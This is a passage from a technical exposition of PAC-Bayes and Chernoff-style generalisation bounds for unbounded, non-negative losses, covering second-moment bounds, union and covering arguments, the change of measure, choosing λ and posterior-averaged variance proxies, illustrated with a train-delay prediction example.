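The two directions of error depend on different tails of the loss. The empirical risk exceeds L(θ) when the sample contains too many large losses, and bounding this error requires the MGF of ℓ at positive λ, which a heavy upper tail can make infinite. The empirical risk falls below L(θ) when the sampled losses are too small, and bounding this error requires the MGF of L(θ) − ℓ. For a non-negative loss, exp(λ(L(θ) − ℓ)) is at most exp(λL(θ)) for every positive λ, so J(λ) is finite however heavy the upper tail is.

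A finite J is not enough for a useful bound, since J also has to be small compared with λ when λ is small. A finite second moment guarantees this. Maurer (2003), in *A Bound on the Deviation Probability for Sums of Non-Negative Random Variables*, gives a short proof, which he credits to a suggestion by Colin McDiarmid:

1. For x ≥ 0, exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2. The two sides are equal at x = 0. Their derivatives are −exp(−x) and −1 + x, and the first is never larger than the second because exp(−x) ≥ 1 − x. So the left side can never overtake the right.
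2. Put x = λℓ and take the mean: E[exp(−λℓ)] ≤ 1 − λL(θ) + λ²E[ℓ²]/2.
3. Since 1 + y ≤ exp(y) for every y, the right-hand side is at most exp(−λL(θ) + λ²E[ℓ²]/2).
4. Multiply by exp(λL(θ)) and take logarithms:

J(λ) ≤ λ²E[ℓ²]/2 for every λ > 0

This is a one-sided sub-Gaussian condition, with E[ℓ²] as the variance proxy. It has no scale parameter because λ has no ceiling, and so there is no second regime. With probability at least 1 − δ,

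L(θ) ≤ L̂(θ) + √(2E[ℓ²] log(1/δ)/n)

For squared Gaussian error with s = 1, E[ℓ²] is 3, and the margin at n = 100 is 0.53, which is better than the sub-exponential 0.61. The second moment is the variance plus L(θ)², and here the bound holds without the L(θ)² term. Because log(1 + v) ≥ v − v²/2 for v ≥ 0, J(λ) is at most λ², which is half the variance times λ², and the margin falls to 0.43. This sharper bound does not hold for every non-negative loss. A 0–1 loss with a 90% error rate violates it, because its rare values are the small ones.

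The difference is much greater for the one-in-100,000 landslide, where b was 1 million and ν² about 15 million. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the second regime applies and the sub-exponential margin is 9,210. Reaching the first regime would take about 614,000 journeys. The second moment is about 10 million, so the one-sided margin is √(2 × 10⁷ × 4.605/1,000), or 303. A sample without a landslide has an empirical risk of about 6, which gives an upper bound of 309 on a true risk of 16. This bound is loose but valid, and it is 30 times smaller than the sub-exponential one.

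It helps to separate what the second moment contributes from what comes for free. For any non-negative loss, steps 1 to 3 of the Chernoff argument prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

−log(E[exp(−λℓ)])/λ ≤ L̂(θ) + log(1/δ)/(nλ)

with no assumption about the tail. The left-hand side is a softened version of the risk, in which very large losses hardly count. For λ = 0.1, say, the landslide barely changes it. The second moment limits the difference between this softened risk and the true risk to λE[ℓ²]/2. Rare large losses come into the bound only at that point.

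Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, use the same calculation in a PAC-Bayes bound. Let M be the largest value of E[ℓ(θ, z)²] over all parameter settings. For a fixed prior π, a fixed λ > 0 and a posterior ρ computed from the data, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior-averaged population risk is at most

posterior-averaged empirical risk + (KL(ρ, π) + log(1/δ))/(nλ) + λM/2

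If the prior and posterior both put all their mass on a single θ, the KL divergence is zero, and the best λ recovers the margin √(2M log(1/δ)/n). Rivasplata and colleagues remark that M is finite when, for example, the loss is sub-exponential. This is true only if the same sub-exponential constants hold for every θ. In the linear regression example, E[ℓ²] is 3s⁴, which is unbounded over w, so M is infinite unless the weights are bounded.

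Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds*, weaken the condition further. They write γ for λ and require J(γ) ≤ γ²K only for γ between two positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂. For a single θ, their margin is log(1/δ)/(γn) + γK, with γ in that interval. Excluding small γ can reduce K. For squared Gaussian error with s = 1, the smallest K that works for all positive γ is 1. Setting γ₁ = 0.5, as in their experiments, reduces K to 0.61 and the margin at n = 100 from 0.43 to 0.40.

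The restriction loosens the bound when n is large, because the best γ for a fixed model shrinks like 1/√n. With γ₁ = 0.5, the margin in this example can't fall below 0.31, even with unlimited data. Zhang and colleagues let γ₁ shrink as n grows when they derive the usual rate. A large γ₁ makes more sense for neural networks. In the PAC-Bayes version, the best γ is √((KL(ρ, π) + log(1/δ))/(nK)), which stays well above zero if the KL divergence is comparable to n.

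Zhang and colleagues also note that, when γ₁ is above zero, a finite mean is enough for some K to exist. Since L(θ) − ℓ is at most L(θ), one can take K = L(θ)/γ₁. But this K makes the bound useless, because the term γK is then at least L(θ) and the margin is larger than the risk itself. This is unavoidable, because no finite upper bound on the risk can be valid for every non-negative loss with a finite mean.

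All of this requires a loss with a known lower limit. If the loss is never below −m, the argument applies to ℓ + m, with the second moment of ℓ + m in place of E[ℓ²]. Some losses have no lower limit. For example, if a network predicts a normal distribution for the delay and its loss is minus the logarithm of the density at the true value, the loss can be arbitrarily negative when the predicted variance is tiny and the predicted mean is correct. Masegosa and Ortega exclude this case by restricting the variances. Without such a restriction, the lower tail needs its own assumption. For one of their bounds on the average gap, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues assume only a limit on the CGF of −ℓ for λ between 0 and some b, which is the half of the sub-exponential condition that controls the lower tail.

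### Where the upper tail still matters

A train company may want to know how often a good network will fail an acceptance test. Suppose the company accepts a network if its average loss over 100 journeys is below 1.5, and the network's true risk is 1. The network fails if L̂(θ) exceeds L(θ) by 0.5 or more, so the company needs a bound on the upper tail. For squared Gaussian error, the sub-exponential bound on this probability is exp(−100 × 0.25/8), about 4%, and the true value is just under 0.1%.

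A finite second moment can't give an exponential bound on the probability that the sample overstates the risk. Suppose a loss exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x ≥ 1, so its mean is 1.5 and its second moment is 3. With n = 1,000, the one-sided bound puts the probability that the sample understates the risk by 0.5 or more below 10⁻¹⁸. But a single loss above 2,000 makes the sample overstate the risk by at least 0.5, and the probability that the sample contains one is about 10⁻⁷. As n grows, the probability of understating the risk by 0.5 or more falls exponentially, while the probability of overstating it by that much falls no faster than 1/n².

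Two-sided control limits the absolute difference between L(θ) and L̂(θ). It requires both tails because it adds their probabilities. For an average of n squared standard normal variables, *Lecture 3* (2016), another set of course notes, gives the limit 2exp(−nt²/8) for t between 0 and 1. The extra factor of 2 raises the margin at n = 100 from 0.61 to 0.65. Proofs of faster rates usually rely on two-sided control too.

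Comparisons with the best model bring in the upper tail as well. Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the empirical risk, and θ* the ones that minimise the population risk. The excess risk of θ̂ is a sum of three differences:

L(θ̂) − L(θ*) = [L(θ̂) − L̂(θ̂)] + [L̂(θ̂) − L̂(θ*)] + [L̂(θ*) − L(θ*)]

The excess risk R(θ̂) − R(θ*) is the sum of three differences, R(θ̂) − R̂(θ̂), R̂(θ̂) − R̂(θ*) and R̂(θ*) − R(θ*), where R is the risk, R̂ is the empirical risk and θ* is the best model. The second is never positive, because θ̂ has the smallest empirical risk. The first is a generalisation gap, so it needs only the lower tail of the loss, but a bound for one fixed θ doesn't cover it because θ̂ depends on the data. The third is large if the best model's empirical risk is well above its true risk, so it depends on the upper tail, but only at θ*. If the loss at θ* has only a finite variance, Chebyshev's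 inequality still bounds the third difference, but with a margin that grows like 1/√δ as the allowed failure probability δ shrinks. Truncated or otherwise robust estimates of the risk can avoid this growth rate.

The most awkward dependence is in the one-sided bound, which requires a value for E[ℓ²]. Using the sample average of ℓ² instead fails for the same reason that the standard error did. If the ordinary errors are normal, a sample of 1,000 journeys without a landslide has an average ℓ² of around 108, while E[ℓ²] is 10 million. The margin is then 1.0, which gives a supposed upper bound of about 7 on a risk of 16.

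Applying the one-sided argument to ℓ², which is also non-negative, bounds E[ℓ²] from above but requires E[ℓ⁴], and bounding E[ℓ⁴] from data in the same way requires E[ℓ⁸]. At some point, one has to make an assumption about large losses. The margin can also be large. For squared Gaussian error with s = 1, E[ℓ⁴] is 105, so with 100 points the margin on E[ℓ²] is 3.1, while E[ℓ²] itself is 3.

A limit on the second moment in terms of the risk works better, because the unknown risk then appears on both sides and one can solve for it. For a 0–1 loss, ℓ² equals ℓ, so E[ℓ²] is simply L(θ). The network that missed on 8% of 10,000 fresh journeys then has a miss rate of at most 8.9% at δ = 0.01, compared with 9.5% from Hoeffding's bound. For squared error with normal errors of mean zero, E[ℓ²] = 3L(θ)² whatever the variance is. Solving for the risk gives

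L(θ) ≤ L̂(θ) / (1 − √(6 log(1/δ)/n))

provided n is above 6 log(1/δ), or about 28 for δ = 0.01. At n = 100 the risk is at most 2.1 times the empirical risk, and at n = 10,000 at most 1.06 times. The user doesn't have to know s², but does have to trust the factor of 3, which describes how heavy the tails of the errors are compared with their variance. Landslides would make it far larger.

Training adds a further complication. Zhang and colleagues observe that earlier PAC-Bayes bounds under a second-moment condition contain the population second moment averaged over the posterior. The posterior depends on the sample, so given the posterior the sample points are no longer independent, and their average is not a reliable estimate. Zhang and colleagues average over the prior instead, and estimate K from the training data before training starts. This removes the dependence but not the landslide.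 For a single θ and a single γ, the smallest possible value of γK is

L(θ) + log(E[exp(−γℓ)])/γ

A sample without a landslide estimates the second term well but underestimates L(θ) by 10. The margin is therefore also too low by 10, which is the part of the risk that the sample missed.

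## How does the bound extend from one model to all parameter settings?

A bound for one fixed θ does not cover a θ selected in training for its low loss on the sample. With enough candidates, the bound will almost certainly fail for the selected θ.

Suppose the train company has 1,000 networks. Each network's errors are normal with variance 1 and independent of the other networks' errors, so each has a true risk of 1. On 100 journeys, each network has a 1% chance of a gap above 0.30, so the chance that at least one has such a gap is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%. The lowest of the 1,000 empirical risks is about 0.60 on average, although that network is no better than the others. If the company picks the network with the lowest empirical risk, a margin of 0.30 is almost always too small, even though it is large enough 99% of the time for each individual network.

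Alquier starts by bounding the largest gap of any θ that training could have picked. The gap of the θ that training does pick can't be larger, so the bound holds regardless of how training works.

### A union bound over N models

The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. This inequality is the union bound. For N settings fixed in advance, allow each a failure probability of δ/N. With probability at least 1 − δ none of them fails, so all N margins hold at once, with log(N/δ) in place of log(1/δ). If the settings share the constants ν² and b, each gap is at most

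max{ √(2ν² log(N/δ)/n), 2b log(N/δ)/n }

For the 1,000 networks with ν² = 4, b = 4, n = 100 and δ = 0.01, log(N/δ) is 11.5 and the margin is 0.96, compared with 0.61 for a single network. Most of the slack comes from the constants rather than the union bound. The Cramér transform with the same union bound gives a margin of 0.53, and the largest of the 1,000 gaps stays below about 0.49 in 99% of samples. The union bound is looser when the networks are nearly identical, because they then fail on the same samples and the sum counts those samples many times.

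The margin depends on the logarithm of N, so a few thousand models add little to it. A neural network has far more settings than that. Alquier considers a small network that classifies images of 100 × 100 pixels into two classes, with 1,000,100 weights that can each be only +1 or −1. That gives 2^1,000,100 settings, so log N is about 693,000. With 10,000 training images, no training errors and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is √(693,220/20,000), or 5.9, although the loss never exceeds 1. (Alquier prints 13.58, an arithmetic slip.) With a million images the margin would be 0.59, so the bound would still allow the network to make more errors than random guessing.

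The analyst can divide δ unequally among the N settings. If setting θ gets the share δπ(θ), where the π(θ) add up to 1, its margin contains log(1/π(θ)) instead of log N. Giving larger shares to the settings expected to do well makes their margins smaller and the other margins larger. The analyst must fix the shares before seeing the sample, so π is a prior in the PAC-Bayes sense.

### Covering a continuous parameter space

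If the weights can be any real numbers, N is infinite. But settings that are close together make similar predictions and have similar gaps, so it may be enough to check a finite set of representative settings. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues define an ε-net as a set of points such that every setting lies within distance ε of one of them.

Suppose θ has d coordinates and lies in a ball of radius R. Suppose also that the loss satisfies a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast it changes with θ:

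|ℓ(θ, z) − ℓ(θ′, z)| ≤ G(z)·‖θ − θ′‖

Here G(z) is a known function of the data point. The argument then has three steps:

1. Choose an ε-net of the ball. For ε up to R, (3R/ε)ᵈ points are enough.
2. Apply the union bound to these points, and call the resulting margin m.
3. Take any θ in the ball and move to it from the nearest point of the net. The move raises the population risk by at most ε·E[G], and it lowers the empirical risk by at most ε·Ĝ, where Ĝ is the average of G over the sample.

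With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every θ in the ball satisfies

L(θ) − L̂(θ) ≤ m + ε(E[G] + Ĝ)

Squared error violates the assumption, made in simpler versions of this argument, that G is a constant. For a linear model with weights of length at most R, G(z) = 2‖x‖(R‖x‖ + |y|), which is unbounded if the inputs are. The analyst can compute Ĝ from the sample, but bounding E[G] requires an assumption about rare large inputs. A crude bound is enough because E[G] is multiplied by ε. With ε = R/n, the last term is usually negligible and log N is at most d·log(3n).

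With n = 10,000, ν² = b = 4 and δ = 0.01, log N is about 103 and m is 0.29 for 10 parameters. For a million parameters, log N is about 10 million and m is in the thousands. Doubling R adds only d·log 2 to log N, but R also affects the tail condition. In the linear-regression example, s² is at most σₓ²(R + ‖w*‖)² + σ² inside the ball, so one pair of constants covers every w in it, and those constants grow with R.

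The main weakness of covering is that each parameter adds about log(3n) to log N, even one that has almost no effect on the loss.

### The change of measure

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid counting settings. They limit the average gap over a posterior ρ, and KL(ρ, π) takes the place of log N. Write E_π and E_ρ for the mean when θ is drawn from the prior and from the posterior. The main tool is an inequality by Donsker and Varadhan. For any function h of the parameters for which the right-hand side is finite,

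E_ρ[h] ≤ KL(ρ, π) + log E_π[exp(h)]

It is known as a change of measure because it bounds a mean under ρ by a mean under π. Alquier's proof is short. Reweight the prior by exp(h), divided by E_π[exp(h)], and call the result π_h. From the definition of the KL divergence,

KL(ρ, π_h) = KL(ρ, π) − E_ρ[h] + log E_π[exp(h)]

The left-hand side is never negative, which proves the inequality. It is zero when ρ = π_h, so the inequality holds with equality for that posterior.

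Fix a prior π and a number λ between 0 and 1/b before seeing the sample. Assume that every θ satisfies the sub-exponential condition with the same ν² and b, and write K = KL(ρ, π) + log(1/δ).

1. For one θ, the mean of exp(λn(L(θ) − L̂(θ))) over samples is at most exp(nλ²ν²/2), as in the Chernoff bound.
2. The limit is the same for every θ, so it also holds after averaging over the prior. Swap the two averages, which is legitimate because the exponential is positive and π does not depend on the sample. The quantity Z = E_π[exp(λn(L(θ) − L̂(θ)))] now depends only on the sample, and its mean over samples is at most exp(nλ²ν²/2).
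3. By Markov's inequality, Z is at most exp(nλ²ν²/2)/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Apply the change of measure with h(θ) = λn(L(θ) − L̂(θ)). On every sample that passes step 3, λn times the posterior-averaged gap is at most KL(ρ, π) + log(1/δ) + nλ²ν²/2.

Dividing by λn gives the PAC-Bayes bound:

E_ρ[L(θ)] − E_ρ[L̂(θ)] ≤ K/(λn) + λν²/2

Step 3 is the only probabilistic step, and it does not involve ρ. The inequality in step 4 therefore holds for all posteriors at once, so an analyst can compute ρ from the data, try many alternatives and keep the best without increasing the failure probability δ. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) gives this bound for any limit on the CGF of −ℓ and credits it to Banerjee and Montúfar. As with a single model, an upper bound on the risk requires only the half of the condition that controls the lower tail.

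The union bound is the special case with N settings, a uniform prior and a posterior that puts all its mass on one setting. In this case, KL(ρ, π) = log N and K = log(N/δ).

With continuous parameters, putting all the mass on one setting makes the KL divergence infinite, so the posterior has to be spread out. Take a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1 for each of d parameters, and a normal posterior with mean m and standard deviation τ. A formula that Alquier uses gives

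KL(ρ, π) = ‖m‖²/2 + (d/2)(τ² − 1 − log τ²)

Apart from the term in m, a parameter contributes 4.1 if τ = 0.01, 0.32 if τ = 0.5, and 0 if τ = 1. The posterior can also use a different width for each parameter. Parameters with little effect on the loss can keep nearly the prior's width and add almost nothing to the bound. For parameters with a larger effect, a wide posterior increases the empirical risk in the bound, because that risk is averaged over the posterior's noise.

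The result bounds the average risk over ρ, which is the risk of a network that draws new parameters for every prediction. Alquier describes two ways to get a guarantee for a more practical predictor. If the loss is convex in the prediction, as squared error is, Jensen's inequality shows that averaging the networks' predictions over ρ gives a risk no higher than the average risk. The other way is to draw a single θ from ρ and use it for every prediction. The bound then contains log(ρ(θ)/π(θ)) at the drawn θ instead of the KL divergence, and the probability 1 − δ is over both the sample and the draw.

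### When b takes over from ν²

As λ grows, K/(λn) falls and λν²/2 rises. Their sum is smallest at λ = √(2K/(nν²)). This value is allowed if it is at most 1/b, which means that K/n is at most ν²/(2b²). The bound on the gap is then

√(2ν²K/n)

If K/n is larger, the sum is still falling when λ reaches 1/b, so λ = 1/b is the best allowed choice and the bound is

bK/n + ν²/(2b)

For ν² = 4 and b = 4 the switch comes at K/n = 0.125. At K/n = 0.1 the best λ is 0.22 and the bound is √0.8, or about 0.89. At K/n = 1 the best λ without the ceiling would be 0.71, but the ceiling is 0.25, and the bound is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. A sub-Gaussian loss with the same ν² would have a bound of 2.8. Doubling each constant in turn shows which one matters:

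| ν² | b | Bound at K/n = 0.1 | Bound at K/n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.89 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.26 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.05 | 8.25 |

At K/n = 1, doubling the variance proxy adds 11% and doubling b adds 83%. b matters more here because a posterior with a large KL divergence can concentrate on very unusual settings. If ρ is the prior restricted to a region with prior probability p, then KL(ρ, π) = log(1/p). A divergence of n therefore lets the posterior concentrate on a region with prior probability e⁻ⁿ, where the risk on the sample may be far below the true risk. The size of such extreme deviations depends on b. K/n can easily be this large when a network has millions of parameters and fewer data points than parameters.

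Both works by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues misprint the last term of the formula as ν²/(2b²) instead of ν²/(2b), and then simplify the whole expression to (b + 1)K/n, which can be too small. With ν² = b = 4 and K/n = 0.13, the simplified expression gives 0.65, while the correct value is 1.02. Their sub-gamma bound, √(2ν²K/n) + bK/n, is correct and has no switch between cases.

For non-negative losses, the second-moment bound of Rivasplata and colleagues does not limit how large λ can be. With the best λ, the bound is √(2MK/n), where M is the largest second moment of the loss. If every setting has normal errors with variance at most 1, then M is at most 3 and the bound at K/n = 1 is 2.4 instead of 4.5. Neither figure is useful here, because the risk is at most 1. The term bK/n matters more for losses with no lower limit and for bounds on how far the empirical risk can exceed the true risk.

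### Choosing λ without looking at the data

The best λ depends on KL(ρ, π), which depends on the sample, but the proof requires a λ fixed in advance. For each λ, the bound from Markov's inequality in step 3 fails on at most a fraction δ of samples. The samples on which it fails may differ between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, so the fraction on which it fails for at least one λ can be larger than δ. Tuning λ on the data is the same error as applying a fixed-θ bound to the θ that training picked. A single fixed model doesn't have this problem, because K is then log(1/δ), which doesn't depend on the sample. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that two earlier papers on sub-Gaussian losses mistakenly tuned λ on the data, and that one team later repaired its result using a different method.

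One option is to guess λ. Where the ceiling has no effect, a guess of r times the best value multiplies the bound by (r + 1/r)/2. A guess that is off by a factor of two therefore increases the bound by 25%, and one that is off by a factor of ten makes it about five times as large.

Alquier fixes a finite grid of values of λ in advance and applies the union bound to them, which adds the logarithm of the number of values to K. The sub-exponential ceiling on λ keeps the grid short. For example, with n = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and ν² = b = 4, the best λ can't be above 0.25 or, since K is at least log(1/δ), below about 0.015. The five values 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64 cover this range and add log 5, or 1.6, to K.

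Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues object that someone has to design such a grid separately for each problem, and that it gives no closed formula. They divide up the possible values of the KL divergence instead:

1. Sort the samples into n groups according to whether KL(ρ, π) is at most 1, between 1 and 2, and so on up to n.
2. In group k, replace the divergence by its upper limit k. The best λ for k is a fixed number that does not depend on the sample.
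3. Allow the bound with this λ a failure probability of δ/n. By the union bound, all n bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Within group k, the number k is less than KL(ρ, π) + 1. Put this back into the bound.

The result is the optimised bound with K replaced by KL(ρ, π) + log(en/δ), so tuning λ adds 1 + log n to that term. If KL(ρ, π) is above n, the theorem gives no useful limit. The method works even when the best λ has no formula.

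With n = 10,000, KL(ρ, π) = 1,000 and the same constants as before, the invalid bound, with λ tuned without a penalty, is 0.896. The method of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues gives 0.901, and the grid of five gives 0.902. Treating λ validly therefore increases the bound by less than 1% when the KL divergence is large. The relative increase is larger when the divergence is small, and at KL(ρ, π) = 1 the valid bound is 68% larger than the invalid one.

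Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also give versions with other groupings. Groups that grow by a factor of e reduce the logarithmic term to log((2 + log n)/δ) but multiply the divergence by e. At n = 10,000 this tightens the bound only if KL(ρ, π) is below about 4.5. Infinitely many groups, with failure probabilities that shrink like 1/k², remove the restriction to divergences below n. An analyst who recomputes the bound as data arrive and stops when the result looks good can similarly divide δ among the sample sizes. This adds 2·log(πn/√6) to K, or about 19 at n = 10,000, where π is the number 3.14159….

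Once the bound holds for all λ simultaneously, the analyst can choose λ and the posterior jointly. For a given λ, the change of measure implies that the bound is minimised by the Gibbs posterior, which weights each θ by π(θ)·exp(−λnL̂(θ)). The ceiling on λ limits how sharply this posterior can concentrate on settings with low empirical risk. If the loss is minus the log-likelihood, λ = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior, as Germain and colleagues show. The sub-exponential bound covers that posterior only if b is at most 1, and the bound's second term is then ν²/2 for any sample size.

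### A condition for every θ or for the prior as a whole

The proof above assumes the same pair of constants for every θ. This is strong, but it does not involve the prior, so an analyst can change the prior without rechecking the assumption. The joint condition of Germain and colleagues looks weaker because it applies to an MGF averaged over the prior and a single data point, and a few badly behaved settings with little prior weight barely affect that average.

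Step 2 of the proof involves the whole sample, so it requires a limit on E_π[exp(nJ_θ(λ))], where J_θ(λ) is the logarithm of E[exp(λ(L(θ) − ℓ(θ, z)))] for one setting θ. The joint condition limits only the single-point average, E_π[exp(J_θ(λ))]. Suppose that, at some λ, J_θ(λ) is 0 for 99.9% of the prior's weight and 0.1 for the rest. The logarithm of the single-point average is then about 0.0001, and multiplying it by n = 1,000 gives about 0.1. But the average that the proof must limit is 0.999 + 0.001·e¹⁰⁰, and its logarithm is about 93.

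In the proofs of their sub-Gaussian and sub-gamma bounds, Germain and colleagues multiply n single-point averages, as if every data point had its own draw of θ. All n points share one θ, so this step is valid only if the limit holds for every θ separately. Their general starting theorem avoids this problem because it contains the prior average for the whole sample. One can instead impose a joint condition on that average, although a normal prior can make it infinite. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* applies the same theorem to losses with a separate upper bound for each hypothesis, which is one way to let the variance proxy depend on θ.

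The variance factor that Germain and colleagues derive for linear regression also does not apply to λ below 1, because it is proportional to 1/λ and they evaluate it at λ = 1. In an experiment with 20 inputs and between 10 and a million training points, their bound was tighter than two bounds for losses cropped to a fixed range. It exceeds the empirical risk by K/n plus a constant of about 0.14. This constant is also the average, over parameters drawn from the prior, of the part of the loss that depends on the prediction error, so no amount of data can bring the bound below the average risk of an untrained model drawn from the prior.

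### Mutual information and the expected gap

The change of measure also gives a bound on the average gap over all samples. Suppose a training algorithm takes the sample S and draws θ from a posterior that depends on S. Compare the pair (θ, S) with a pair in which θ comes from π and is independent of S. Applying the change of measure to pairs, and using steps 1 and 2 of the PAC-Bayes proof for the independent pair, gives

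E[L(θ) − L̂(θ)] ≤ D/(λn) + λν²/2

where D is the KL divergence between the distributions of the two pairs. D is smallest when π is the average of the posteriors over all possible samples. It then equals the mutual information I(θ; S), which measures how much knowing the sample reduces uncertainty about the parameters.

There is no δ, because the proof does not use Markov's inequality. There is also no difficulty with λ. The mutual information is a fixed property of the algorithm and the data distribution, so the best λ doesn't depend on the sample. The expected gap is at most

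√(2ν²I(θ; S)/n) if I(θ; S)/n ≤ ν²/(2b²), and bI(θ; S)/n + ν²/(2b) beyond

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues require the condition to hold for every parameter setting θ, because a joint condition would involve the average posterior, which is hard to know. They trace the sub-Gaussian case to Xu and Raginsky and the general case to Bu and colleagues.

The company in the earlier example tests 1,000 equally good networks on 100 journeys and picks the one that does best. Each network is equally likely to win and the sample determines the winner, so the mutual information is log 1,000, or 6.9. With ν² = b = 4, the bound on the expected gap is 0.74, while the actual value is about 0.40. If the company had picked a network at random, the mutual information and the expected gap would both be zero.

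An expected gap of zero doesn't rule out large gaps on individual samples, since positive and negative gaps can cancel. Analysts also usually can't compute I(θ; S), because it depends on the unknown data distribution. The bound mainly helps explain how dependence on the data leads to overfitting. It fails for a deterministic algorithm with continuous data and weights, because the mutual information is infinite. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues apply such bounds to algorithms that add noise to the weights at every training step, such as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.

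## What changes when each parameter setting has its own variance proxy?

A PAC-Bayes bound that uses the same pair of constants for all parameter settings needs constants large enough for the worst setting. In the linear regression example, weights w with normal errors of variance s² have ν² = 4s⁴ and b = 4s². Suppose s² is at most 1 for every setting except one, where it is 10. That one setting raises the common ν² from 4 to 400, which makes the bound √(2ν²K/n) ten times as large, even if training never gets close to that setting.

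In *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses*, Casado, Pérez and colleagues (2024) replaced the limit shared by all parameter settings with an average over the posterior, partly because image classifiers with the same architecture can have very different cumulant generating functions.

### The PAC-Bayes-Chernoff theorem

As before, J_θ(λ) is the logarithm of E[exp(λ(L(θ) − ℓ(θ, z)))], which involves only the lower tail of the loss. Write

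κ = (KL(ρ, π) + log(n/δ)) / (n − 1)

With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior ρ and every λ > 0 satisfy

E_ρ[L(θ)] − E_ρ[L̂(θ)] ≤ κ/λ + E_ρ[J_θ(λ)]/λ

The proof uses the Cramér transform I_θ(t), the largest value of λt − J_θ(λ), and goes like this:

1. By the Chernoff bound, the gap of a fixed θ is at least t with probability at most exp(−n·I_θ(t)). Since I_θ(t) never decreases as t grows, n·I_θ(gap) is at least c with probability at most exp(−c). An exponential variable with mean 1, written Exp(1), has exactly this tail. The limit is the same for every θ.
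2. For an Exp(1) variable Y, the mean of exp(aY) is 1/(1 − a) when a < 1. With a = (n − 1)/n, it follows that the mean of exp((n − 1)·I_θ(gap)) over samples is at most n. With a = 1 the mean would be infinite, which is why the theorem has n − 1 instead of n.
3. Average over the prior, swap the two averages and apply Markov's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the prior average of exp((n − 1)·I_θ(gap)) is at most n/δ.
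4. The change of measure with h(θ) = (n − 1)·I_θ(gap) then gives E_ρ[I_θ(gap)] ≤ κ for all posteriors at once.
5. For any particular λ, I_θ(gap) is at least λ·gap − J_θ(λ). Averaging this over ρ and dividing by λ gives the theorem.

The Cramér transform puts gaps for different parameter settings on a common scale. A gap of 0.5 may be ordinary for one setting and a one-in-a-million event for another, but n·I_θ(gap) satisfies the same tail bound for both.

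A particular λ appears only in step 5, after the probabilistic part of the proof, so the analyst can use the data to choose it. The drawback is the log n inside κ. Casado and colleagues stress that this optimisation is exact, whereas the method of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues is approximate. In practice the difference is tiny. With n = 10,000, KL(ρ, π) = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and ν² = b = 4 for every setting, both methods give 0.901.

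The log n comes partly from choosing n − 1 in step 2. Any m below n also works if it is fixed in advance, in which case log(n/(n − m)) replaces log n and m replaces n − 1. At n = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and KL(ρ, π) = 1, taking m = 9,000 reduces κ by about 40%. For large divergences, n − 1 is close to the best choice.

### Averaging the proxy

If the loss of each θ is sub-Gaussian with its own proxy ν²(θ), then J_θ(λ) is at most λ²ν²(θ)/2. Choosing the best λ gives the corollary

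E_ρ[L(θ)] − E_ρ[L̂(θ)] ≤ √( 2·E_ρ[ν²(θ)]·κ )

Suppose the posterior puts 0.9 of its mass on settings with proxy 1 and 0.1 on settings with proxy 100. The average proxy is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. With n = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and KL(ρ, π) = 100, the bound is 0.50, about a third of the 1.51 given by a common proxy of 100.

Most of the remaining 0.50 comes from the bad settings, which contribute 10 of the 10.9. An analyst could drop them from the posterior. If the prior splits its mass between the good and bad settings as the original posterior does, and the posterior is equally far from the prior within each group, dropping them raises the KL divergence by only log(1/0.9), or about 0.1. The bound then falls to 0.15.

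The same averaging improves the second-moment bound of Rivasplata and colleagues, because the second moment of a non-negative loss can serve as ν²(θ). Their bound uses the largest second moment over all parameter settings, which is infinite in linear regression with unrestricted weights, but the posterior average can be finite. For example, with one input of variance 1, label noise of variance 1, and a normal posterior centred on the true weight with standard deviation 0.1, the posterior average of E[ℓ²] = 3s⁴ is 3.06.

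### The older average under the prior

The theorem that Germain and colleagues start from also allows a different CGF for each setting. For a λ fixed in advance, it limits the gap by

(KL(ρ, π) + log(1/δ) + log E_π[exp(n·J_θ(λ))]) / (λn)

Settings with a large proxy can dominate this prior average even when the prior gives them little weight. Suppose the prior puts 0.9 of its mass on proxy 1 and 0.1 on proxy 100. With the same n, δ and KL divergence as before, the best possible λ gives 1.43. Reducing the prior weight of the large-proxy settings to one in a million lowers this only to 1.35. A posterior that avoids these settings does not directly reduce the exponential term, because that term does not contain ρ.

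In *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, the squared range of each hypothesis's losses enters the bound through an average of this kind.

The posterior average itself is older than the theorem of Casado and colleagues, however. For a fixed λ, the mean of exp(n(λ·gap − J_θ(λ))) over samples is exactly 1 for every θ. Applying Markov's inequality and the change of measure to this quantity gives

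E_ρ[L(θ)] − E_ρ[L̂(θ)] ≤ (KL(ρ, π) + log(1/δ))/(λn) + E_ρ[J_θ(λ)]/λ

*Finite sample behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the Poisson model* (2026) proves its generic PAC-Bayes inequality by the same subtraction. *Relative Information Gain and Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) builds on a bound for sums of independent variables that it traces to a 2007 monograph by Olivier Catoni. The PAC-Bayes-Chernoff theorem goes further because its inequality holds for all λ at once, though a short grid of λ values would achieve nearly the same thing.

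### The posterior that minimises the bound

Let ψ(θ, λ) be an upper limit on J_θ(λ). For a fixed λ, minimising the bound over ρ means minimising

KL(ρ, π) + (n − 1)·E_ρ[λL̂(θ) + ψ(θ, λ)]

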